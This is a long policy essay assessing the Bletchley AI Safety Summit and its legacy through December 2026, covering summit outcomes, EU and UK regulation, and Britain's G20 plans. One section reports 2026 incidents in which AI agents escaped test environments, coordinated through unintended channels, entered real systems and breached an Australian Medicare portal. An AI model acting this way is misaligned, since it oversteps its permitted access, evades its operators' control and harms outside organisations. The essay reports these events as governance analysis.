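The Oxford paper's main argument for the summit series was that no other forum was dedicated to the most capable AI systems. That argument is less convincing now that the UN has its own expert panel, which has already published a brief on loss of control. Leaders looking for action on severe risk have also turned to the UN. The leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI as the UN's annual gathering of world leaders opened in September 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push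 for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

A group of countries wanted mandatory testing, a shared system for reporting incidents and possibly a new UN-backed institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) named Finland and Norway among them. Their programme was more demanding than anything agreed at previous summits in the series, and they proposed it before the Geneva summit.

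The summits still have some advantages over the UN. In Seoul, companies from several continents made their own promises alongside governments. Rösti seemed to think the UN was weaker on this point. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reported that he spoke for about 40 countries in calling for "genuinely multi-stakeholder" processes, in which companies, researchers and campaigners have a real part. The United States may also be easier to involve in the summits, since it voted against the UN's scientific panel but endorsed the New Delhi text.

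The summit series still has a role in bringing the main AI companies together with the American and Chinese governments to discuss the most dangerous models, which the UN would find hard to do. Recent hosts haven't used it much for this. If the Geneva summit is mainly a general conference on AI's benefits, it will be competing with the UN at including nearly everyone, which is what the UN does best.

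### Did a broader agenda keep more countries in?

Supporters of the later summits can reply that a series limited to extreme risk would have died out. Most countries have no company that builds frontier models, so their governments would have little to do in a yearly discussion of how to control other countries' companies. They have more reason to discuss how their schools, hospitals and farms might use AI. France and India might not have wanted to host a meeting on extreme risk, and the series needed new hosts to continue.

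The number of countries endorsing the summit texts supports this up to a point, since it roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi.

But later hosts expanded the guest list at the same time as the agenda. Britain had invited a small group to keep the discussion focused, so the later increase in attendance does not show that the subject had kept countries away. Brazil, Kenya, Indonesia and Rwanda all came to Bletchley to discuss frontier AI. The broader agenda also did not persuade the United States or Britain to sign the summit declaration in Paris.

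A broader agenda probably helped the series survive, mainly by giving new countries a reason to host. But it didn't require them to stop discussing severe risks. Under the Oxford plan, India could have held a large summit on access to AI while a smaller group worked on thresholds for dangerous models.

### The meetings lasted better than their purpose

The summit series has continued, as Chatham House forecast, even after the government that started it left office and American policy changed. But calling it permanent would overstate its position, because it reliably meets only one of the five requirements, and no standing body would be responsible for finding a new host if one withdrew.

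Joint work on the risks of frontier AI, the original purpose, mostly stopped at the summits after Seoul. It continued in Bengio's report and the national testing institutes, which have their own staff and do not depend on each new host's interest in the subject.

Supporters who had valued the promise of future meetings were right that these would happen, but agreeing to host a summit did not commit a government to discussing the same subject. Ciaran Martin expected two camps to go on disagreeing, and the one more worried about missing out on AI's benefits has been winning since Paris. The Swiss MPs' campaign is the most serious attempt so far to reverse that. The simplest test of its success will be whether governments in Geneva return to the thresholds they left unfinished after Seoul.

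## Were the critics right about present harms, company influence and missing rules?

The critics were right that the summit would produce no binding international rules, and partly right about present harms and company influence. Later summits spent more time on the harms AI already causes, but did not protect anyone from them. There is no public record of a company accepting a burden at Bletchley that it had opposed. By December 2026 the European Union had binding rules for the most capable models, but Britain still had no law on frontier AI. The best evidence in the summit's favour came in 2026, when AI agents broke out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems.

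### Did talk of catastrophe displace present harms?

Governments have limited time and money, so the effort they devote to an unlikely catastrophe is not available for ordinary problems. Ciaran Martin, who supported the summit, gave an example in his article for the Blavatnik School of Government. A decade or two earlier, governments had warned of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor", a single devastating attack on computer networks. Martin thought that threat had turned out to be close to non-existent. Meanwhile, governments paid too little attention to the flaws in ordinary software that let attackers steal data and disrupt public services every day.

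Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute thought the same thing was happening with AI. In comments that the University of Oxford collected after the summit, he said researchers had spent a decade developing technical and policy remedies for the harms of existing systems, and that a summit on frontier AI effectively ignored them. Lulu Shi, an education lecturer, said surveillance, for example, was already punishing people from marginalised groups.

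The summit's programme partly supports the critics. Only one of the eight roundtables was about AI's effects on society, but Computer Weekly reported that related concerns came up at others. Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, reported from the science table that the most important issue was whose conversation this was. She warned against letting a very small number of people hold so much power again, and against building technology for only a few languages. Tino Cuéllar, who chaired the table on the international community, did not want AI to become "a province in the Global North".

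The countries that signed the declaration also listed human rights, fairness, privacy and bias among the issues they needed to address. An article in The Conversation said earlier fears of a summit dominated by talk of human extinction had been "somewhat misplaced", but called the list too jumbled to be much use. For instance, privacy appears separately from human rights, although it is one of them, and the signatories did not say which values should come first when two conflict.

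Unions complained that the organisers had excluded workers. After the first day's discussions, Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, wanted more unions, workers and "ordinary people" at future summits. Later hosts invited many more countries, and Switzerland has opened its preparatory events to campaigners.

It is much harder to find a protection that resulted from this. France put the future of work on its programme, and India wanted everyone to benefit from AI, but the texts from both summits were voluntary. The critics' 2023 open letter included the example of a worker fired by an algorithm. None of the four summits gave such a worker a new right to challenge the decision.

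New protections came from national and European law instead. Narayan, the British AI minister, said in an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, that he had banned the use of AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and had announced a social media ban for under-16s. An EU ban on "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people, began to apply in December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

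European law also seems to contain a clear case of displacement. The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including many that help decide whom to hire or fire, who gets a loan and whom the police should watch. These duties cover almost exactly the harms described in the open letter. But in July 2026 the EU postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The EU's powers over the most capable models took effect in August 2026.

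Fear of catastrophe does not seem to have caused the delay, though. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper from March 2026, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues attributed a general retreat from regulation in the EU to pressure from industry, fear of an American backlash and the wish for economic growth.

The later summits also fit poorly with the displacement theory. If talk of catastrophe had been holding back action on present harms, such action should have become easier from Paris onwards, when governments mostly stopped talking about catastrophe. Instead, the summits turned to investment and access to AI. The critics were right that the summits would do little about present harms, but they were probably wrong to blame talk of catastrophe.

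Two of the institutions that came out of Bletchley fit their explanation better. The UK institute stopped focusing on bias in 2025, and Bengio's team dropped bias and privacy from the scientific report in 2026. The UN panel covers many of the subjects that Bengio's team left out, but the institute's work on bias had no such obvious replacement.

### Did the companies shape the outcome?

Companies and related organisations made up about a third of the guest list, fewer than academic and civil society bodies. On the second day, however, ten companies joined the testing agreement and only three civil society representatives took part in the discussions.

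The most prominent speaking role for a businessman came after the formal sessions, when Sunak interviewed Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, for nearly an hour. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, called the interview a mistake and said technology executives' financial conflict of interest disqualified them from regulating themselves. Even Martin thought the interview was a "silly decision".

The companies also described their own safety policies at the roundtables. Van Huffelen told reporters that these sounded very nice but were "a bit like school kids marking their own homework". She said the companies wanted more time to study their models before governments regulated them, and also wanted to release the models because they thought only ordinary users could test them properly. She left believing that governments needed to regulate as fast as they could.

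Her account shows that the companies argued for their interests and that at least one minister was unconvinced. Participants in the roundtable on developers also wanted regulation, so the companies did not control the discussions, though they may still have influenced what governments did.

*Rishi Sunak’s AI plan has no teeth*, a November 2023 Guardian article by Max von Thun and Georg Riekeles, made the critics' most direct argument. Von Thun and Riekeles wrote that large companies were promoting the idea that society would be safe only if those companies had exclusive control over AI models. They argued that the organisers had prioritised the companies' views over those of civil society and had fixated on "far-fetched existential risks". As a result, they wrote, the summit did not meaningfully address the power of dominant corporations, which they considered the biggest threat to safety.

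They thought the voluntary testing agreement made this worse because it gave the same corporations a privileged place in discussions about regulating them. They wanted governments to enforce competition law aggressively and impose tough obligations on companies that control access to important markets.

Martin defended the summit by arguing that if Britain had not hosted it, no other country would have held a better one, and there would have been no meeting at all. Governments might then have repeated their mistake with the internet, which engineers built without security in mind. He also thought Britain needed a partnership with the companies investing billions in AI if it wanted to make progress soon.

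But Martin shared some of his opponents' concerns. He listed "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to their own advantage, among the main challenges after Bletchley, and he did not want American and Chinese companies to keep their hold on the industry. His defence gives a good reason for holding the summit, but it is a weaker answer to von Thun and Riekeles, who mainly objected to the summit's terms.

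One test of their charge is what the companies gave up. The leading American ones had already promised the White House to test their models before release, so Bletchley mainly added a role for governments. This was a real concession for the three companies that later gave Britain early access, but there is no sign that they had opposed it.

The companies could also withdraw the early access they had granted the institute. *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026), described weeks of talks with the companies and the US government to keep that access. These included a gathering of leading developers hosted by King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland. The talks succeeded, and by 12 October institute staff were testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A government with a legal right to see the models would have had less need to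 negotiate.

Felipe Thomaz, who teaches marketing at Oxford, made a stronger accusation than von Thun and Riekeles. He called the summit and President Biden's executive order on AI the result of a successful year of lobbying by the largest companies. He argued that governments had protected those companies from small competitors by requiring government approval before release. But nothing agreed at Bletchley required such approval. New competitors have also kept appearing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in November 2026 that Chinese developers were releasing more and more cheap models that anyone could download.

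It is also unclear how much lobbying the companies needed to do at Bletchley. Sunak wanted AI to bring jobs and investment. Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that the next British government had pledged to regulate AI but concentrated on securing American investment. A government that wants investment may avoid burdening companies even if they don't lobby it.

Governments also have far less money and expertise than the major AI companies. Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that Britain's initial £100 million for its institute was less than those companies spend in a week. They also cited a report that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels had grown by more than half in four years.

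The open letter implied that the summit would neglect present harms and favour large companies, which proved partly right. The summits produced no protections against the harms named in the letter, and the companies kept control over access to their models. But the companies did accept government testers, and their critics were at least able to speak at the summits.

### What binding rules exist in December 2026?

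Chatham House correctly forecast that Bletchley would not deliver an international regulatory framework. No later summit has delivered one either, and the series has not produced a treaty. Britain, the United States and the EU did sign a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights in September 2024, but negotiators had started work on it in 2022, the year before Bletchley.

The strongest binding rules are in the EU's AI Act and go far beyond anything agreed at Bletchley. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale in the EU. It can also fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026).

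The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before Sunak announced his summit. Lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models later, and the European Parliament voted for its own version of them in June 2023, before the summit met. France and Germany signed the testing statement at Bletchley. That same month, they lobbied to weaken the rules because they feared for their companies' competitiveness, and according to Wilkinson and colleagues, they succeeded.

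The new powers have not yet been seriously tested. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests. Some lawyers think the law does not cover such tests because it exempts research, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

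In the United States, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. His own 2026 order relies on voluntary access, although the government has used export controls to force a company to withdraw models. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

Britain, which started the summit series, has no equivalent. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that each sector's regulators were best placed to deal with its AI risks, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Financial regulators, for example, would oversee a bank's use of AI. This leaves a gap for general-purpose models, whose developers may not belong to any regulated sector.

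Narayan suggested in the autumn that Britain did not need a new law. He claimed that the country had effectively banned superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

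John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that this was an overstatement. A copyright owner can sue a developer who trains a model on their work without a licence, but the training is unlikely to be a crime. A developer could also train a model abroad and then sell it in Britain. So copyright law makes it expensive to train a frontier model in Britain, but does little to protect British people from a dangerous one.

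By then the government was already seeking some new powers. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly aims to protect essential services such as hospitals and power companies from attack. The amendment's stated purpose was to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The details would follow in secondary legislation, after consultation with industry.

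In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) read the same clause as granting a much broader power. If an energy company used an AI model, the government might be able to treat the model's developer as a critical supplier, even if that developer was based abroad. Ministers could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and penalise it if it refused. Smith objected that Parliament would have little time to examine such a large change.

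She also warned that regulation was already slowing access to new models. She cited GovAI research in which 7% of releases reached Britain later than the United States or not at all, compared with 11% in the EU. Those figures are a reasonable argument for caution, but Britain had no frontier AI law, so companies must have had other reasons for the delays there.

The bill was not yet law in early December, and the Lords were due to consider it again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). It would require regulated organisations to give a first warning of a serious cyber incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. If it passes with the AI clause intact, ministers may gain some control over developers whose models support essential services. Britain would still lack a law specifically for frontier AI, such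 as one that sets out when a model is too dangerous to release.

### Why governments have not agreed on global rules

Wilkinson and colleagues argued that the problem went much deeper than poor summit planning. The United States has most of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it gains little from a treaty that limits them. China could not accept inspections that gave outsiders access to its companies' model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Without inspections, neither country could be sure the other was keeping its promises.

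Most other countries depend on the two for technology, so many have put access to AI ahead of strict rules for fear of losing out economically. International bodies such as the UN cannot enforce rules against powerful members, and national regulators often lack the staff and computing power to check what companies tell them. Wilkinson and colleagues added that governments increasingly disagree about basic facts, which makes it harder to decide when a risk calls for action.

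They concluded that rapid progress might be possible only after a crisis. The Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986 led to international agreements on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new global rules for banks. In both cases, experts had understood the dangers beforehand, but governments had not acted.

Since people make poor decisions in a hurry, the paper recommended preparing for emergencies. Governments could draft treaties that they could adopt quickly, and agree on "red lines" for unacceptable risks. They could give their AI institutes a formal role in emergencies, and develop ways to shut down a dangerous model. Rival governments could also set up private channels with each other.

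This account explains well why the summits failed, and it matches most of the reasons Chatham House gave in 2023 for expecting no global rules from Bletchley. It is less useful as a forecast, because it acknowledges that many crises lead to bad rules or none. The EU and California also passed their laws without waiting for a disaster, so the deadlock applies mainly to agreements between rivals.

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gave the central principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is collecting evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety.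 A convention would normally bind the countries that ratified it, while a compact could be as voluntary as the Bletchley Declaration.

### Did the agent incidents of 2026 prove the summit right?

Burnham's principle was close to one of the two main subjects at Bletchley, a subject critics had often treated as speculation. Heloise Stevance, a scientist at Oxford, complained in 2023 that discussion of AI safety focused too much on dangers "closer to sci-fi than real life". AI agents at the time were still too unreliable to prove her wrong.

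In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 7 September about incidents that summer at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute. In each case, people gave an agent a task and left it to work alone for hours or days. One agent used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through channels nobody had intended them to use. Some agents entered real systems or tried to persuade real people to do things for them.

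These incidents are good evidence that the summit chose a serious subject. The declaration had warned of "unintended issues of control", and within three years AI systems were doing things their operators had not asked for or expected. Governments that had worked only on bias or employment during those years would have been less prepared. Britain's institute already had more than 100 technical specialists who could investigate.

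However, the incidents do not show that AI is likely to cause human extinction, or even a catastrophe. The agents were working on tasks people had given them. According to Narayan, every incident arose in testing or development, sometimes after staff had deliberately weakened the safeguards. Some tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. Some models had been told they were in a simulation, and kept treating the real internet as part of it. Narayan said that existing security measures and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents.

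If he was right, the incidents support Martin's view at least as much as they support fears of extinction. Martin thought most AI dangers were manageable if developers made their systems secure from the start and were legally liable when they did not.

Narayan's reassurance calls for caution because he is the minister responsible for the institute, which had itself caused one of the incidents. He also acknowledged that the organisations affected had all met their own countries' cybersecurity standards, so ordinary precautions had not been enough to protect them. By early October, Breese could point to further reports of agents attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada, which Narayan's statement may not have covered.

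The incidents also do not show that the summit's measures worked. Companies had promised in 2023 to help governments look for dangerous behaviour, but several of the strongest models still got out of control during tests. At best, the testers learned something from failures that better precautions could have prevented.

They also don't show that present harms mattered less. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The breach was both a loss of control of the kind discussed at Bletchley and a present harm to a public service that millions of people use.

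The Medicare case supports the critics most strongly on missing rules. The Australian government did not learn of the June break-in until September. Nothing OpenAI signed at Bletchley required it to report such an incident, and the British committee found in November that developers in Britain still had no general duty to do so.

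## How much of what followed is owed to the summit, and what did Britain gain?

The summit series and the International AI Safety Report would probably not exist without Bletchley. The summit also sped up government testing of AI models, although companies had already promised Britain early access. Other measures of autumn 2023, including President Biden's executive order on AI, would probably have appeared anyway. Britain gained a respected testing institute, the job of coordinating the institute network, and some ability to bring governments and companies together, though it did not become the home of a global regulator. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to use these gains in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20.

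### How to tell what the summit caused

A forecast about the summit can match later events that had other causes, the most obvious being ChatGPT. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a GovAI paper on British policy, says ChatGPT raised concern that Britain's light-touch approach to AI was insufficient, and that the government responded with the summit and the institute. Other governments had seen ChatGPT too, so two that acted in the same month may both have been reacting to it rather than to each other.

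Nobody can know what would have happened without the summit, but the timing of governments' work gives some indication. Anything they had started before Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023 would probably have continued without it. Work that depended on a decision made at Bletchley probably would not have happened, or would have taken a different form.

An intermediate possibility is that the summit made something happen sooner. An official who has to finish a policy before her minister flies to a summit may finish it months sooner than she otherwise would have, without changing its content. Ciaran Martin was describing this effect when he said that bureaucracies work to deadlines.

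### Did the deadline prompt the other announcements of that week?

Cuéllar wrote a week after the summit that it had "spurred other jurisdictions" to act faster. His examples were Biden's executive order, a draft G7 code of conduct for AI developers, and a UN panel to advise the secretary-general. He also mentioned the appointment of the first director of the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

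The three government initiatives had all begun before the summit could have had much influence. The G7's leaders launched the process behind their code in May 2023, weeks before Sunak's announcement, and wanted results by the end of the year. The White House said in July that it was preparing an executive order. That same month, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the Security Council about his plans for an advisory body.

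The summit may still have affected when these measures were ready. Guterres named his advisers on 26 October. Biden signed his order on 30 October, the day the G7 released its code, and Vice President Harris could then arrive in Britain with an American policy to present. Cuéllar gave no evidence beyond this timing, though, and he was not neutral, because Carnegie, which he led, had worked with the British on parts of the summit and had argued for the expert panel and the testing commitment.

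Some commentators drew the opposite conclusion from the same dates. They saw the American order and the G7 code, published two days before the summit, as dismissive of Britain's own attempt to agree on principles. BFPG's *AI safety summit a new era for global tech governance* (2023), from a British foreign policy think tank, reported this view but disagreed, calling the inclusion of everyone who mattered, above all China, the summit's "singular success".

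BFPG was right that neither an American order nor a G7 code could have secured China's signature. But the American order went further than the summit on companies' duties. It required certain companies to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests if their models could threaten national security, whereas at Bletchley companies only agreed to cooperate.

The order did not last, however. President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, while British testing continued on a voluntary basis.

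The US institute is a better example of something the summit hastened. Harris announced it in London on the summit's first day, six days after Sunak had announced the British one. The British had recently considered proposing a single institute for several countries, so the subject was already under discussion. Biden's order had separately required NIST, the American standards agency, to write guidelines for testing AI. The United States would therefore have done some of this work without Bletchley, but perhaps not so soon or through a new institute.

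### What would probably have happened without Bletchley

The table sorts the main outcomes by how much they probably depended on the summit. These are judgements, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Outcome | Role of the summit | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Summit series | Unlikely without it | South Korea and France agreed at Bletchley to host the next two meetings. |
| International AI Safety Report | Unlikely without it | Britain commissioned the report there and still helps to run it. |
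| UK institute | Hastened | Britain already had a taskforce with £100 million, which it made permanent at the summit. |
| US institute | Hastened | Harris announced it in London during the summit, but work on testing guidelines was coming anyway. |
| Early access for British testers | Hastened | Three companies had promised access in June 2023. |
| Companies' safety frameworks | Hastened | Britain asked for safety policies before Bletchley, and companies promised fuller ones in Seoul. The White House had already obtained broader pledges. |
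| Institute network | Hastened | The parties that proposed it in Seoul had backed the testing agreement at Bletchley. The EU and the United States were already planning joint tools. |
| China's AI safety association | Hastened | Its founders responded to the British and American institutes, but Chinese scientists' concern was older. |
| US order, G7 code and UN advisory body | Likely anyway | All three were under way or planned by July 2023. |
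| EU AI Act and Council of Europe treaty | Likely anyway | Work on both began before 2023. |
| US–China talks of 2026 | Likely anyway | The two governments held them outside the summit series, nearly three years later. |

Bletchley's contribution is less certain for the scientific report than for the summit series. The UN panel would probably have given governments a global assessment of AI by 2026 even without Bletchley, but the panel's first report came more than two years after Bengio's interim report.

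The summit most often gets too much credit for Britain's early access to AI models. Sunak had already announced in his London Tech Week speech of June 2023 that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models. These were the same three companies that gave the institute regular access by 2026.

The summit made that promise more public and brought other companies and governments into it. This had some practical value, because MPs could later ask ministers whether the companies had done what they agreed at Bletchley. But this does not show that the companies gave British testers access because of the summit.

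### Did Britain become a leader?

Nobody created the global regulator in London that Sunak talked about in June 2023. Britain's closest equivalent is its role coordinating the institute network, which cannot make or enforce rules.

The UK institute's reputation is a more solid gain. In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (2026), Cavanaugh and Singer call the institute the anchor of Britain's role in international discussions of AI. They write that it was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models that year, so that it could look for vulnerabilities before anyone used the models in critical infrastructure.

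Two months after they published this in July, the White House asked American companies to make Britain wait for new models. The institute's expertise had not changed, but its access turned out to depend on the US government as well as on the companies.

Burnham, a Labour prime minister, credited his Conservative predecessor with the institute on 30 November. He called the institute a "global asset", according to a transcript published by Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee. This is good evidence that both main parties support the institute. It is weaker evidence of the summit's effect, since the taskforce that became the institute already existed.

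Sunak had also forecast that leadership in safe AI would bring Britain more jobs and investment. The best evidence for this comes from AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems for the organisations that use them. Cavanaugh and Singer wrote that an assurance industry employing more than 12,500 people had "spun up around" the institute, but they did not show how many of those people would have had the same jobs without it. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still wrote that AI assurance exports "could become" a valuable source of growth.

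Other obstacles to investment have little to do with safety. Some British data centre projects face fifteen-year waits for a grid connection, according to Cavanaugh and Singer, and industrial users pay about three times American prices for power. Britain could lose a data centre for either reason, even with an excellent testing institute. Sunak's forecast cannot be judged, because nobody has separated the institute's effect on jobs and investment from other influences.

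Emad Mostaque's hope that Britain could become an AI superpower has not come true. Cavanaugh and Singer were unsure whether Britain would even have access to the most important systems, or on what terms.

Matthew Gill's forecast that British influence on AI might already have peaked in November 2023 was partly right. Britain's influence on the summits declined after the Seoul summit, which it had helped to organise. But its influence on testing grew, since several foreign institutes now use its software.

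### Did Britain undermine its own work in 2025?

Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, credited Britain with starting the summit series, creating the scientific report and inventing the model for AI safety institutes. But she argued that the government had then turned away from AI safety to align itself with Washington, and asked whether its achievements were "castles made of sand".

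Rachovitsa's evidence included the refusal to sign in Paris and the institute's new name. She also cited smaller changes in wording, such as the institute replacing "societal impacts" with the vaguer "societal resilience" in its public material and removing references to unequal outcomes and public accountability. She thought officials who stopped naming these risks would eventually stop studying them, and that unstudied risks are easy to dismiss as speculative.

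She also reported that Britain and the United States had proposed a new name for the institute network, but the proposal was rejected. The director of South Korea's institute said in response to the two countries' new policies that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". But the network dropped "safety" from its name that December, as Britain had wanted, and Britain became its coordinator at the same time.

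Rachovitsa exaggerated when she wrote that the British and American institutes now focused only on security. The UK institute continued to study loss of control, which she would count as a safety risk, and it gained access to Mythos after its name changed. Its technical work seems to have continued fairly well despite the shift towards security.

The damage to Britain's diplomacy was greater. Burnham now wants other governments to agree that humans must keep control of AI. Britain had refused to sign the Paris text 21 months before he set out this principle, and had since endorsed a New Delhi declaration that did not mention risk. Other governments have some reason to wonder whether British policy will change again when Washington's does.

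### Who signed the Dumfries House Principles?

Britain's claim to be good at bringing rivals and companies together was tested several times in late 2026. The first test began with the King's gathering of AI leaders at Dumfries House in September. Those present included Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, OpenAI's finance chief and Britain's AI minister, according to *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026).

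The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions, continued the talks in confidence. It published ten principles on 4 December, the day the King held a reception at Buckingham Palace. Under the principles, AI should serve people and the environment, its benefits should be shared fairly, and humans should remain responsible for the decisions with the greatest consequences, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). The principles also include a call for "prudence at the frontier".

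Faisal noted that the Dumfries House Principles have no list of signatories and no means of enforcement. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) instead refers to contributors, including participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's George Osborne, a former British chancellor, welcomed the principles, but welcoming a text commits a company to even less than signing a voluntary agreement.

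As a commitment, the Dumfries House text is weaker than the Bletchley testing statement, which at least listed its parties. It does show that Britain can still attract the heads of the most important AI companies, but the link to the 2023 summit is fairly weak. The foundation had helped to prepare for Bletchley by holding a discussion between leading AI researchers and Chinese participants, but its director said the 2026 gathering would have been impossible without the King's "unique convening power", which Britain had before the summit.

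### The plan for a global code in 2027

Burnham has set himself the harder task of brokering a global agreement on AI. In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly about his plans for AI during Britain's G20 presidency. Koopman (2026) reported in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* that he thought governments, not technology companies, should take the biggest decisions about AI. He presented Britain as an "honest broker" for the agreement, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*.

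The Manchester Compact that he proposed on 30 November rests on four principles, which the Prime Minister's Office called guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

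The second and third go beyond the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments only encouraged companies to be transparent. But a principle does not specify which incidents a company must report, or how soon. The UK institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain will take over the presidency. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

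The institute has already influenced the government's position. In a letter to Burnham dated 29 November, it warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it stressed that this was highly uncertain. Burnham read the passage to MPs the next day and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. In 2023 the prime minister had to rely much more on what companies and outside academics told him.

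The G20 presidency rotates among countries, so Britain would have held it in 2027 without Bletchley. The summit contributed the institute's experience and a precedent for an agreement that includes both the United States and China.

Parliament is pressing for something firmer than a compact. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened a long-term inquiry into AI in October with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. Byrne, its chair, said officials had admitted the government had not decided how or when to act, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee is also collecting evidence on a global convention for 2027, but only the government can negotiate one.

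The government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain will therefore be asking other countries to accept rules that it has not yet imposed on itself, and if the talks fail, it will have lost at least a year.

They could easily fail. The White House opposes global governance of AI, as EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026) reported in October. Burnham has tried to make his proposal easier for Washington to accept by using President Trump's word "guardrails", telling MPs that this way "we are all talking the same language". He also said people in the AI companies had told him some intervention was needed.

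Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico story, listed further difficulties: China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable. It called the plan a "coalition of the willing", which suggests a smaller agreement among countries that already want one.

That would be much easier to reach, and Britain has done it before, with the 2023 testing statement. But Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argued that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. An agreement without them would leave out most of the developers it was meant to restrain.
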